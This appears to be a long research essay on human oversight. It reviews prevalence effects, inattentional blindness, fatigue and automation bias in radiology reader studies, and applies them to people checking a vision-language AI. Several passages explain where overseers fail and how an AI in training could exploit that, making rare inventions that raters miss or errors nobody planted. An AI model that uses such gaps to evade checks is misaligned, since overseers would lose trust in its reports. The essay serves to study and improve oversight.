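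Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found evidence for both. When the share of displays with a target changed, people's criterion and the time they took to answer "absent" changed too, but their d′ stayed the same. Eye-tracking studies also fit this account. People often fail to look at rare targets, and when they do look at one, they are more likely to reject it than they would a common target. However, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects the quitting explanation for moving displays, so that explanation may not hold for video.

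A newer explanation for why people miss rare targets is that they get bored and their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people each searched for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10 percent of displays for some participants and 50 percent for others. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. They were less accurate when their minds had wandered. On displays with a target, they also reported more mind wandering when targets were rare. Once the statistical models included mind wandering, including prevalence did little to improve their predictions of accuracy.

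Dewis and colleagues do not attribute the whole effect to mind wandering, partly because the difference between some of their models was small. They also measured mind wandering rather than inducing it, and people who sense that they just answered carelessly may be more likely to report that their minds were wandering. If they are right that mind wandering contributes to the effect, a minimum viewing time would do little good, because people can take longer without looking carefully. Participants whose minds were wandering took slightly longer over displays without a target.

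In other experiments, rarity had the opposite effect. People judging whether faces were threatening or research proposals unethical applied the label more freely as clear examples became rare. One proposed reason is that they got no feedback. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) examines the role of feedback in visual search. Lack of feedback can't be the whole reason, because Fleck and Mitroff's participants also got none and still missed rare targets. Ambiguity may matter too, since a face can be slightly threatening, while a hammer is plainly a tool. Raters of a steadily improving AI system might therefore overlook its few clear errors while objecting to more and more borderline ones.

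### What reduces the prevalence effect

Most attempts to reduce the effect have failed. Becker and colleagues list several, including a forced delay before answering, splitting the display in half, and using an eye tracker to show people which areas they had not yet searched. Filming participants made them more accurate overall but did not reduce the difference between rare and common targets.

The effect did disappear when experimenters asked people which item looked most like a target, instead of whether a target was present. But people then name a suspect in every display, and when other researchers added a second question about whether the suspect really was a target, the effect came back. An overseer could similarly name the claim most likely to be false in each AI description. That would be useful if someone else, or a separate tool, could check those claims with little effort.

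*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when monetary rewards differed between targets than when all targets earned the same amount. Prevalence still had a stronger influence than reward.

The best-supported remedy is to show people more targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven manipulations that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Only inserting bursts of displays with frequent targets and feedback improved the detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms.

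Becker and colleagues scattered such displays, which they call probes, throughout the task. In an experiment with 102 students, scattered probes worked about as well as a single burst, and neither increased false alarms. However, a T among Ls is so unambiguous that people rarely give false alarms under any conditions, so both methods could still increase false alarms with harder images.

When people searched for both a T and an O but the probes contained only one of these letters, the probes did not improve detection of the other. The eye-tracking experiment helps explain why. Probes raised the share of targets found from 68 to 76 percent, but people still inspected about 17 of the 24 letters. They mainly changed the order of their search, looking first at letters that resembled the more common probe. A further experiment suggested that feedback was not essential, and that probes work by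 making people think targets are more common.

Developers can plant errors to measure their raters, and the same errors could also serve as probes. But if the planted errors are all wrong colours and miscounted objects, raters may get better at spotting those without getting better at spotting a hand that only seems to hold a cup. A model in training can also learn to make errors that nobody thought to plant.

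### Rare errors in a mostly accurate system

An overseer who checks a mostly accurate AI system is searching for rare targets. As training makes the system more accurate, the overseer is likely to miss a larger share of the errors that remain.

A particular kind of error can be much rarer than the overall error rate suggests. Mitroff and Biggs note in *The ultra-rare-item effect* that about 0.5 percent of mammograms show cancer, but fewer than 0.05 percent show architectural distortion, one particular sign of it. They analysed millions of searches from a game in which players had to spot 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 percent of items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of items that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Some of this gap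 could be due to how recognisable the items were, and players had less at stake than professionals do.

If overseers behaved like these players, the penalty needed to deter a model from inventing a detail would depend heavily on how common that type of invention was. At a catch rate of 92 percent, a penalty of about a tenth of the gain would be enough. At 27 percent, it would have to be at least 2.7 times the gain. With a smaller penalty, training would make the rare invention more common. Overseers would start to notice it as it spread, which might limit the increase, but by then the model would be producing it regularly.

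### Experts who look and do not see

In 2013 Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 experienced radiologists to look for lung nodules in five CT scans, each with 100 to 500 images. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last scan. It was 48 times the size of an average nodule and faded in and out over five images. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* recounts that 20 of the radiologists did not report the gorilla, although they spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it. Eye tracking showed that 12 of the 20 had looked straight at it.

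This is inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something unexpected while attending to something else. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review that found five such studies in radiology, reports that some of them used unexpected findings that would matter to a patient, such as a large breast mass. This matters because the gorilla result alone could merely show that radiologists are good at ignoring irrelevant things. Expertise offers only partial protection. None of the untrained people in Drew's study noticed the gorilla, but *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* argues that expertise can sometimes make inattentional blindness worse.

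An overseer with a list of claims to check can fail in the same way. If an AI report on a lung scan describes three nodules but leaves out a mass elsewhere in the chest, the overseer will look at the nodules, and no claim will direct them to the mass. Radiologists partly address this problem by learning to search for incidental findings, which are possible problems unrelated to the reason for the scan. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* explains that some use specific search strategies to find them and do not rely on chance.

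Finding one abnormality can also make a radiologist less likely to notice another, an effect called satisfaction of search. In mammography, for example, a radiologist may find a suspicious area in one breast and overlook a cancer in the other. *Why we still miss breast cancers* recommends following a fixed search pattern and then making a second systematic pass.

Satisfaction of search could distort reward signals in at least two ways. A rater who finds an obvious error in a long description may stop looking and so fail to penalise the other errors. In a pairwise comparison, the rater may find an error in one answer and choose the other without examining it. Training would then favour answers whose errors take longer to find over answers with fewer errors.

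### How a reader study works

Researchers test radiologists with reader studies, in which several clinicians interpret the same scans under different conditions. A typical one goes as follows:

1. The researchers collect scans with a known reference standard, such as a biopsy for the cancers and years of uneventful follow-up for the clear cases.
2. They enrich the set, which means including far more disease than a clinic would see.
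3. Each reader interprets every scan without knowing the answer. To compare two conditions, readers go through the set once under each, usually weeks apart so that they forget the scans.
4. The researchers calculate sensitivity and specificity, allowing for chance differences among both readers and scans. Six readers who each examine 50 cancers make 300 decisions, but one invisible cancer can account for six misses.

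Enriching a test set with cancers saves a lot of time. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) found that readers in English breast screening took an average of 69 seconds per woman, and that screening detected cancer in 0.82 percent of women. At those rates, a set with 50 cancers would need about 6,100 women and take each reader nearly 120 hours, compared with about two hours for an enriched set of 50 cancers and 50 clear cases.

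Experiments on image inspection can be less realistic than normal work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 scans with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancer rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 scans in a single session. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in normal work than in that session. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites the study for radiologists' miss rates as high as 30 percent.

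This is strong evidence that enriched sets overstate how well radiologists do in practice, but it does not isolate prevalence as the cause. The special session also differed from normal work in its setting, and the radiologists knew they were in a study. In a 2003 laboratory experiment that Fleck and Mitroff cite, Gur and colleagues varied prevalence and found no significant effect on readers' accuracy.

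A reader study also differs from practice because no patient suffers if a reader misses a cancer. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues point to several studies in which radiologists performed differently in experiments and in practice, which researchers call the laboratory effect. Its size and direction are hard to predict, so researchers can't simply correct for it. For AI training, laboratory results may even be more informative than results from practice. A person who rates image descriptions for a training set rarely sees any harm from a missed error, so their situation is closer to a study participant's than to that of a doctor with a patient.

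### How often radiologists miss cancers and disagree

*ESR Essentials*, a set of European recommendations, says that 15 to 40 percent of cancers in screened populations come to light between screening rounds. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, give national figures per thousand women screened:

| | United Kingdom | United States |
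|---|---|---|
| Time between screenings | 3 years | 1 year |
| Cancers detected at screening | 8.6 | 4.2 |
| Cancers detected between screenings | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Share of these cancers detected between screenings | 25% | 18% |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 33 | 93 |

Some cancers detected between screenings grew after the scan, so not all of them are misses, and a three-year interval leaves more time for such growth. The 25 and 18 percent figures are therefore a poor way to compare the two countries' readers. *Why we still miss breast cancers* reports that readers misdiagnose 10 to 30 percent of cancers at screening, and that nearly half of missed cancers are visible on earlier images in hindsight. The recall figures show a clearer difference between the countries. American readers send almost three times as many healthy women for further tests at each screening, which suggests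 that they have a lower threshold for suspicion.

The 2016 paper also shows how often two readers disagree. Two readers examined the mammograms of each of almost 1.2 million women in England, and they disagreed about whether to recall 3.5 percent of the women. Disagreements were nearly as common as recalls, since the programme recalled only 4.2 percent of the women. The disagreement rate was 6.1 percent for women attending their first screening and 2.7 percent for those who had attended before. Earlier images probably help readers tell a new lesion from a harmless feature that has been there for years.

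Even these figures may understate how much readers would disagree if they worked separately. Only 16 of the 46 screening centres had systems designed to hide the first reader's decision from the second. At the others, some second readers may have looked at the first reader's decision and followed it.

### What a second reader adds

English screening centres use double reading for every woman. When the two readers disagree, a third reader or a group makes the final decision. In the 2016 trial, 13 centres used a single third reader and 33 used a group.

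A second reader leads to an extra cancer being detected only if the first reader missed it, the second noticed it and the arbitrators agreed with the second. Per thousand women, there were about 35 disagreements and fewer than nine detected cancers, many of which both readers presumably spotted. At least three-quarters of disagreements were therefore about women in whom screening found no cancer. This makes arbitration important, because a panel that always sided with the more suspicious reader would recall many more healthy women, and one that always sided with the less suspicious reader would lose the benefit of the second reading.

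Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report that European screening programmes recommend double reading, and that Australia prefers it because it increases sensitivity. Their trial can't measure the gain, since both of its groups had two readers. The extra reading time is easier to estimate. At 69 seconds per woman, a second reading of a thousand women's mammograms takes about 19 hours. If the second reader accounted for one of the nine cancers found, that extra cancer would take about 19 hours of expert time to find, plus time for arbitration.

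Laboratory results on double reading are mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one experiment in which a second searcher reduced the prevalence effect and another in which it did not. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* compared double screening with catch trials, which are planted cases much like Becker's probes, and found that the catch trials did not give better sensitivity. The gain from a second reader, as from any second overseer, depends on how many of the same cases both miss.

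Screening with two readers and arbitration still misses some cancers. In the 2024 follow-up of the English data, screening detected cancer in 8,761 women, and another 2,046 developed symptoms and were diagnosed within three years. This second group made up 19 percent of the total, though some of their cancers were probably not visible at the time of screening.

### Does accuracy fall as people tire?

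Most evidence that fatigue harms the reading of medical images comes from experiments, but *Fatigue in radiology* describes two studies of clinical records. Ruutiainen and colleagues examined 8,062 images read by 10 trainee radiologists on shifts of more than 10 hours. They counted major discrepancies, which are differences between the preliminary and final readings that could have affected the patient. They found these in 2 percent of reports from the last two hours of the shifts and 1 percent of earlier reports. Hanna and colleagues analysed about 2.9 million examinations and found that major discrepancies were more frequent on longer shifts, on busier shifts and later in a shift.

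Neither study could randomise when a scan arrived, and long or busy shifts may bring sicker patients and harder scans, which would produce more discrepancies even without fatigue. A discrepancy shows only that two readings differed, whereas a biopsy can show which was right.

The 2016 English trial tested a way to counter the vigilance decrement. Two readers each work through the same batch of mammograms, with a median of 35 women per batch. If vigilance falls during a batch and both readers follow the same order, they are least vigilant for the same women. If one reader starts from the other end, each woman near either end gets at least one fresh reader. Software randomly assigned 37,724 batches to be read in the same order or in opposite orders, and 360 readers took part.

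Reversing the order made no difference. Screening detected cancer in 0.88 percent of women in the opposite-order group and 0.87 percent in the same-order group. Recall and disagreement rates were also almost identical. The researchers had hoped to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, and the trial was large enough for the 95 percent confidence interval to exclude a gain that big. Some readers skipped around in the batches, so about 13 percent of women in the opposite-order group did not get the intended reading, but this is unlikely to have hidden a large effect.

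The reversal had little to correct, because a single reader's chance of detecting a cancer was nearly the same at the 40th case as at the first. The 2024 analysis joined consecutive batches and followed readers for up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, which for most of them meant over two hours. It found no significant fall in cancer detection or sensitivity. Readers sped up from an average of 74 seconds per woman to 55, and the share of women they recalled fell from 4.7 percent at the start to 3.2 percent at the 200th case. Since cancer detection did not fall significantly, most of the women they stopped recalling were healthy.

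This analysis compared cases within sessions and did not randomise session length, so Taylor-Phillips and colleagues looked for other explanations. Readers showed the same pattern whichever end of the batch they started from, which rules out a difference between the women at the two ends. The pattern also appeared within sessions of any given length, so it was not caused by faster, less suspicious readers working for longer. The researchers favour the explanation psychologists give for rare targets, that over a session readers stop searching sooner and demand more evidence before recalling a woman, while their d′ stays about the same.

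A Norwegian study of 610,104 women and 148 radiologists had earlier reported a small but statistically significant fall in cancers detected. The two studies look contradictory, but their estimates are close. The English analysis expresses its result as a change in the odds of detection for every five extra cases. Compounding that change over 100 cases makes it comparable with the Norwegian figure:

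| Change over the first 100 cases | England | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | about 4% fewer (from 11% fewer to 2% more) | 5% fewer |
| Recalls | 21% fewer | 19% fewer (healthy women only) |

The English data are therefore compatible with no decline in detection or with one as large as Norway's, but they rule out a very large one. In both countries, the fall in recalls was several times larger in relative terms than any fall in detection. The Norwegian study did not check, as the English trial did, whether readers had moved difficult cases to later in the session, and it left out cancers that appeared between screenings.

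When readers started again after at least eight hours away from reading, they recalled 5 percent of women and their specificity was at its lowest. A simple fatigue theory would instead predict that breaks restore accuracy. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) had found a similar pattern in four years of records from one English centre, where recall rates were higher in the first 10 cases after a break than in the next 10. An overseer who has just sat down may therefore reject true claims that the same person would accept an hour later. Developers who collect verdicts in very short sessions would get more of these rejections.

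The English results do not show that people can inspect images indefinitely. The trial did not record how long readers had been working or how tired they felt. On a typical day, a reader went through two batches, which takes about 80 minutes at average speed. Readers at the end of a 10-hour shift have worked far longer, so Ruutiainen's and Hanna's findings and the trial's could all be true. The trial's readers were also accredited specialists who examined at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, and they could set their own pace and take breaks when they chose, which Mackworth's observers could not.

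## Reader studies in which the AI is sometimes wrong

Radiologists increasingly read scans with an AI system's answer already on the screen. When that answer is wrong, they face the same task as an overseer checking a false sensory claim. Several research teams have studied this situation by deliberately giving doctors false answers and counting how often the doctors accepted them.

In many of these studies, seeing a false claim made people less likely to judge the image correctly. Automation bias means accepting a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it, or failing to look because the machine raised no alarm. It complicates the formulas for deterring false claims, which assume that the claim itself does not affect the overseer's catch rate.

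### Wrong ratings on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first 10 suggested ratings were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

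| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, and correct suggestions probably raised the 80 percent figures above their unaided scores. If the inexperienced readers would have scored 60 percent unaided, for example, wrong suggestions lowered their score by 40 points and correct ones raised it by 20. These 11 readers had an average of five months' experience, according to Diagnostic Imaging.

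Because the AI system was simulated, the researchers could choose exactly which suggestions would be wrong. A real system's errors tend to fall on particular kinds of image, which radiologists may find harder or easier than the 12 in the experiment. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the readings had no consequences for patients and that the error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use. Sánchez concludes that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but does not show how large the effect is in routine screening.

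An error rate of 30 percent makes the overall damage look worse than it would be in practice. Inexperienced readers were right about 62 percent of the time over the 40 test mammograms. If only 5 percent of suggestions had been wrong and the readers had reacted in the same way, they would have been right about 77 percent of the time. But they might have reacted differently, because people who see a wrong suggestion every few minutes have more reason to be suspicious than users of a more accurate system. The prevalence effect would also make rare errors easier to miss. The experiment may therefore understate how often people accept each error a good system makes.

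Accuracy is also an indirect measure of automation bias, because a reader can reject a wrong suggestion and then choose a different wrong answer. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of radiology residents, instead counted only answers that matched the AI's incorrect suggestion. Even so, very experienced readers in the mammogram experiment correctly rated fewer than half of the images with wrong suggestions. If overseers caught fewer than half of an AI's false claims, a penalty for each caught claim equal to the gain from each uncaught one would not deter the AI from making them.

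### False reassurance and false alarms

Researchers need the same people to read the same images with and without a wrong AI answer to find out whether it turns right decisions into wrong ones. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays four times, in sessions at least a month apart. Half of the X-rays showed lung cancer. The radiologists decided for each X-ray whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan.

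The first session had no AI. In the other three, the screen showed a sham AI result, "Normal" or "Abnormal", which the experimenter also read aloud. Four X-rays with cancer were labelled "Normal" and eight without cancer were labelled "Abnormal". The researchers varied whether the radiologists believed the AI result would stay on file, and whether a box marked the suspicious area on X-rays labelled "Abnormal". They excluded one radiologist who had partly guessed the purpose of the study. The table covers only the 12 mislabelled X-rays.

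| Session | Cancers missed | Healthy patients sent for CT |
|---|---|---|
| No AI result | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept on file, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Without the AI, the radiologists rejected about 49 percent of the findings that it would later report falsely. After seeing the false label, they rejected only 14 percent. To deter an AI system in training from such false alarms, the penalty would have to be about 1.1 times the gain in the first case and 6.1 times in the second.

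The percentages are imprecise because five radiologists judging four mislabelled cancers made only 20 decisions per session. The difference between 33.0 and 20.7 percent therefore amounts to two or three decisions. An older experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, which Bernstein and colleagues cite, had a similar result. Readers without detection software identified 46 percent of the cancers that the software had missed, while a separate group who used the software identified 21 percent.

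The readers in these experiments may have looked less carefully, or they may have looked just as carefully and drawn a different conclusion. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used eye tracking to study this. Ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms first without AI and six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers that the tool had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it.

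In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, an article on the study, Hall (2026) quotes Taib's explanation that readers searched less when the tool failed to highlight the right area. But readers made only about 6 percent fewer fixations (pauses of the eye) per second, 0.44 compared with 0.47, while detections fell by almost half. Some readers may well have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it.

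The tool's false alarms had the opposite effect to the one Bernstein and colleagues found. On the 14 mammograms with false alarms, specificity rose from 21 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a case in which six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area when reading alone, but only two did with AI. The tool gave each marked area a score and displayed those scoring at least 10 out of 100, so a low score on a suspicious-looking area may have reassured readers. A false mark, unlike a missing one, also shows readers where to look. The researchers deliberately included many images on which the AI was wrong, and the unaided readers had done very badly on these healthy cases, which left a lot of room for improvement.

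### Which readers are misled

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial software that looks for aneurysms, bulges in the blood vessels of the brain. Nine radiologists each read 20 scans twice, once with the software and once without, at least four weeks apart. The software raised at least one false alarm on half of the scans. The table shows how often readers rated the falsely marked vessels as certainly free of an aneurysm.

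| Readers | Without AI | With the false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Inexperienced readers also recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of these false findings with AI, compared with 9 without it. Across all readers, most of the ratings that rose with AI were for vessels that the same reader had confidently called clear without it.

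The inexperienced readers also gained the most, finding 69 percent of the aneurysms without AI and all of them with it. Their specificity fell from 81 to 66 percent, but with so few scans the drop was not statistically significant. The more experienced readers had little to gain from relying on the software because they already found at least 94 percent of the aneurysms without it. Each group had only three readers, and the reference standard was usually the agreement of two senior specialists rather than a more definitive test.

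Experts can be misled too. Wrong suggestions misled very experienced readers in Dratsch's experiment, and Taib's readers had worked in the field for many years. The type of error may explain part of the difference between these studies and the aneurysm study. A specialist can check a marked vessel directly, but no single feature settles whether a rating on a scale of suspicion is right. The aneurysm study also concentrated on false alarms. Many of its readers said they trusted the software to have been tuned for high sensitivity, and they showed little concern about aneurysms it might miss. Missed findings caused the trouble for Taib's readers.

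### When AI support improves the average

An AI system that sometimes misleads people can still make them more accurate overall. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* compared readings with and without AI of 150 mammograms, half of them from women with breast cancer. Readers distinguished cancers from healthy cases better with AI. HealthManagement reports that they took about the same time, 30.8 seconds with AI and 29.4 without. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a pathology AI assistant that improved overall performance but led readers to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases.

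*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) examined the effects of AI support and of how common cancer was. It used mammograms from 758 women in a Swedish screening programme, half of whom turned out to have cancer. Three radiologists read them all as a double-reading team, first without AI and six weeks later with it. The researchers also had the decisions other radiologists had made at the women's original screening, where cancer was rare. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

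| Decisions by | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening radiologists | 61% | 98% | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% | 2.2 | 0.6 |

The study radiologists were much readier to suspect cancer than the original radiologists. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think these readers gradually realised that cancer was common in the set and adjusted without noticing. But prevalence was not the only difference, because the original radiologists, unlike the study radiologists, also knew about earlier biopsies and any symptoms the women had reported.

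When the study radiologists used the AI, they behaved more like it. Its developers had tuned it for ordinary screening, so it rarely flagged a healthy woman. With its help, the radiologists recalled 71 fewer healthy women but detected 23 fewer cancers. They missed 39 cancers that they had caught without AI and caught 16 that they had missed without it. In the individual readings, almost all the changes were from "suspicious" to "clear". Readers in one position made 66 of these changes, 25 of them in cancer cases, and only 2 in the opposite direction. Readers in the other position made 102, 32 of them in cancer cases, and only 4 in the opposite direction.

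Whether this is an improvement depends on how many extra false alarms are acceptable for each additional cancer found. But average accuracy is the wrong measure for someone training an AI system. A radiologist who copied every answer from an AI that is right 95 percent of the time would also be right 95 percent of the time, but would catch none of its errors. The radiologist's approval would be useless as a training reward because every claim would receive it. AI advice can therefore improve people's diagnoses while making them worse at overseeing the AI.

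### A second reader who checks the AI's opinion

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) obtained a more encouraging result in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. A first reader, either one of five radiologists or a commercial AI system, marked suspicious areas on mammograms from 220 women. A second reader, one of four other radiologists, could accept the marks, dismiss them or add new ones. The study randomized the source of the marks for each woman and whether the second reader knew it.

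After accounting for whether the first opinion was correct, the odds that the second reader's final decision was correct were about twice as high when that opinion came from AI rather than a colleague (odds ratio 2.14, 95 percent confidence interval 1.45 to 3.15). Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. For example, if second readers corrected 40 percent of their colleagues' errors, this ratio would mean they corrected about 59 percent of the AI's. Most of the advantage came from dismissing the AI's false alarms.

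Even so, final decisions were less accurate when AI went first, because the AI made more errors to begin with:

| First reader | Accuracy of first opinion | Accuracy of final decision |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 74.0% | 80.8% |
| Radiologist | 84.5% | 85.0% |

The second readers improved the AI's opinions by almost seven points and their colleagues' by half a point, but this did not close the gap. The researchers had set the AI's threshold to find about as many cancers as the human first readers did, and at that setting it raised many more false alarms. A different threshold might have changed the ranking.

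It isn't clear that the second readers were more sceptical of AI, because the AI's errors may have been easier to spot. Second readers corrected 63 percent of the AI's false alarms over large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21 percent of those over harmless lumps. The statistical model accounted for whether the first opinion was right, but not for how obvious an error was. An experiment that Sánchez describes avoided this problem by attributing the same wrong advice either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced physicians' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

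However, second readers' correction rate rose from 13.6 to 19.1 percent when they were told who had given the first opinion. Because the readers who were told were chosen at random, easier errors can't explain the difference. Scepticism also led second readers to dismiss 13 correct AI marks on cancers.

### Correcting reports drafted by AI

A draft report contains many claims, so it is closer than a single label to what a vision-language model produces. Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports* and Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* describe experiments in which five radiologists read about 750 chest X-rays. *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025) used 35 chest X-rays and eight readers, who were doctors and medical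 students. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) used 20 chest CT scans and three readers. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), radiologists reported how long they had spent on CT reports. All of these studies found that drafts or prefilled answers saved time.

| Study | Images | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health Imaging | Chest X-rays | 34.2 s | 19.8 s |
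| Applied Radiology | Chest X-rays | 25.8 s | 19.3 s |
| Khoobi and colleagues | Chest X-rays | 88 s (free text), 37 s (template) | 25 s |
| Acosta and colleagues | Chest CT | 573 s | 435 s |
| *NV-Reason-CT* | CT | 26.3 min | 13.1 min |

Faster reporting might harm oversight if readers spend less time looking at the image, but not if they only spend less time typing. Khoobi and colleagues separated these two effects better than the other studies did, because they also tested a form with fixed fields and no AI. The form alone accounted for 51 of the 63 seconds saved. Filling in the AI's answers beforehand saved the other 12 seconds, and eye tracking detected no significant further change in how readers looked at the X-ray. With only eight readers, though, the study could have missed a modest reduction in looking.

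In the same experiment, readers who corrected the AI's answers moved the reports away from the expert view on balance. The researchers measured agreement with the majority view of six experts using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Readers who filled in the form themselves scored 0.60, those who corrected the AI's answers scored 0.71, and the AI alone scored 0.81. Khoobi and colleagues see the gap between the last two scores as a sign that readers engaged critically with the AI's answers. If developers had used the edited reports as training targets, though, the AI would have learned from answers worse than its own. This AI had an advantage, since it had trained on more than 120,000 X-rays from the hospital that supplied the test images, and half of the readers were novices.

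#### Planted errors

Acosta and colleagues had GPT-4 draft reports from the findings in the original reports, then planted one to three errors in half of the drafts. An independent radiologist counted the clinically significant errors in the finished reports. Reports that began as AI drafts averaged 0.27 errors (about 8 in 30 reports) and the others averaged 0.38 (about 11 in 29). The difference was not statistically significant.

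That is only partly reassuring. The radiologist counted all errors in the final reports, so the totals don't show what share of the planted errors survived. Only about 15 of the finished reports had started from a draft with planted errors. Readers without AI started from a standard template that described a completely normal chest, so the comparison was with a draft that omitted findings whenever the patient was ill.

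The three readers also responded very differently. Average time fell from 717 to 398 seconds for one but rose from 947 to 1,015 for another. Acosta and colleagues cite Yu and colleagues (2024), who found that the effect of AI assistance varies widely among radiologists. A developer who measures the effect of drafts on a few raters may therefore learn little about their effect on the rest.

#### Omissions and false additions

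The reporting software in the planted-error study highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, whether true or false, so readers had a list of possible false additions to check. It could not highlight findings that the draft had left out. The review *For the record*, which covers AI-written notes of medical conversations, also suggests that omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

Omissions also seem to be more common than false findings. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, describes a large study of chest X-ray reports in which evaluators found omissions in 18.5 percent of ratings of AI reports and false findings in 11.3 percent. Radiologists' reports showed the same pattern at slightly lower rates, 17.8 and 9.7 percent.

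Reviewers may also consider invented findings unimportant. For *RadMatch* (2026), a benchmark for methods that evaluate radiology reports, researchers planted errors that they considered clinically significant. Four radiologists reviewed the reports and graded 71 percent of the invented findings as insignificant. In reports with five to seven planted errors, they logged an average of 4.2 errors per reading. If reviewers' grades set the penalty, the model would receive only a small penalty for most invented findings, even when reviewers notice them.

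Two reviewers often correct different things. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) had three radiologists mark the sentences and omissions they would correct in AI reports. Of 369 corrections, 295 came from only one of the three. Either the other two overlooked real errors or the one objected to harmless wording, and we can't tell which from the counts alone. In both cases, a model trained on one radiologist's edits would learn more about how that radiologist edits than about what the scans show.

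Studies closer to normal work have found benefits from AI drafts, but they mostly measure the finished report. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists who edited AI drafts averaged 4.36 for report quality, compared with 4.12 for those who wrote their own reports. The average could be higher even if the radiologists who edited drafts overlooked more of the AI's errors, provided that the AI made fewer errors than they would have made themselves.

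### What reduces the effect of wrong advice

Having radiologists reach their own conclusion before they saw the AI's brought little benefit in an experiment led by the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers shifted 30 percent of the AI's ratings by one category. When the AI's rating came first, radiologists followed the wrong one in 36.1 percent of cases. When they had already made their own assessment, they abandoned a correct rating for the AI's wrong one in 33.9 percent. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes reaching a conclusion first as the easiest available protection against anchoring on someone else's answer.

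The two percentages measure slightly different things, because the first may include readers who would have chosen the wrong rating anyway, while the second counts only correct answers that became wrong. The second still shows that a first impression protects people only weakly if they can revise it.

The table compares this remedy with others. The starting rates differ between studies, so the size of each change matters more than the final rate.

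| Change | Outcome measured | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reading before AI advice (AuntMinnieEurope) | Wrong advice followed | 36.1% | 33.9% |
| Heatmap added to AI advice (AuntMinnieEurope) | Wrong advice followed | 36.1% | 17.8% |
| Box around suspicious areas (Bernstein and colleagues) | Mislabelled cancers missed | 33.0% | 20.7% |
| AI result deleted, not kept (Bernstein and colleagues) | Healthy patients sent for CT | 86.0% | 80.5% |
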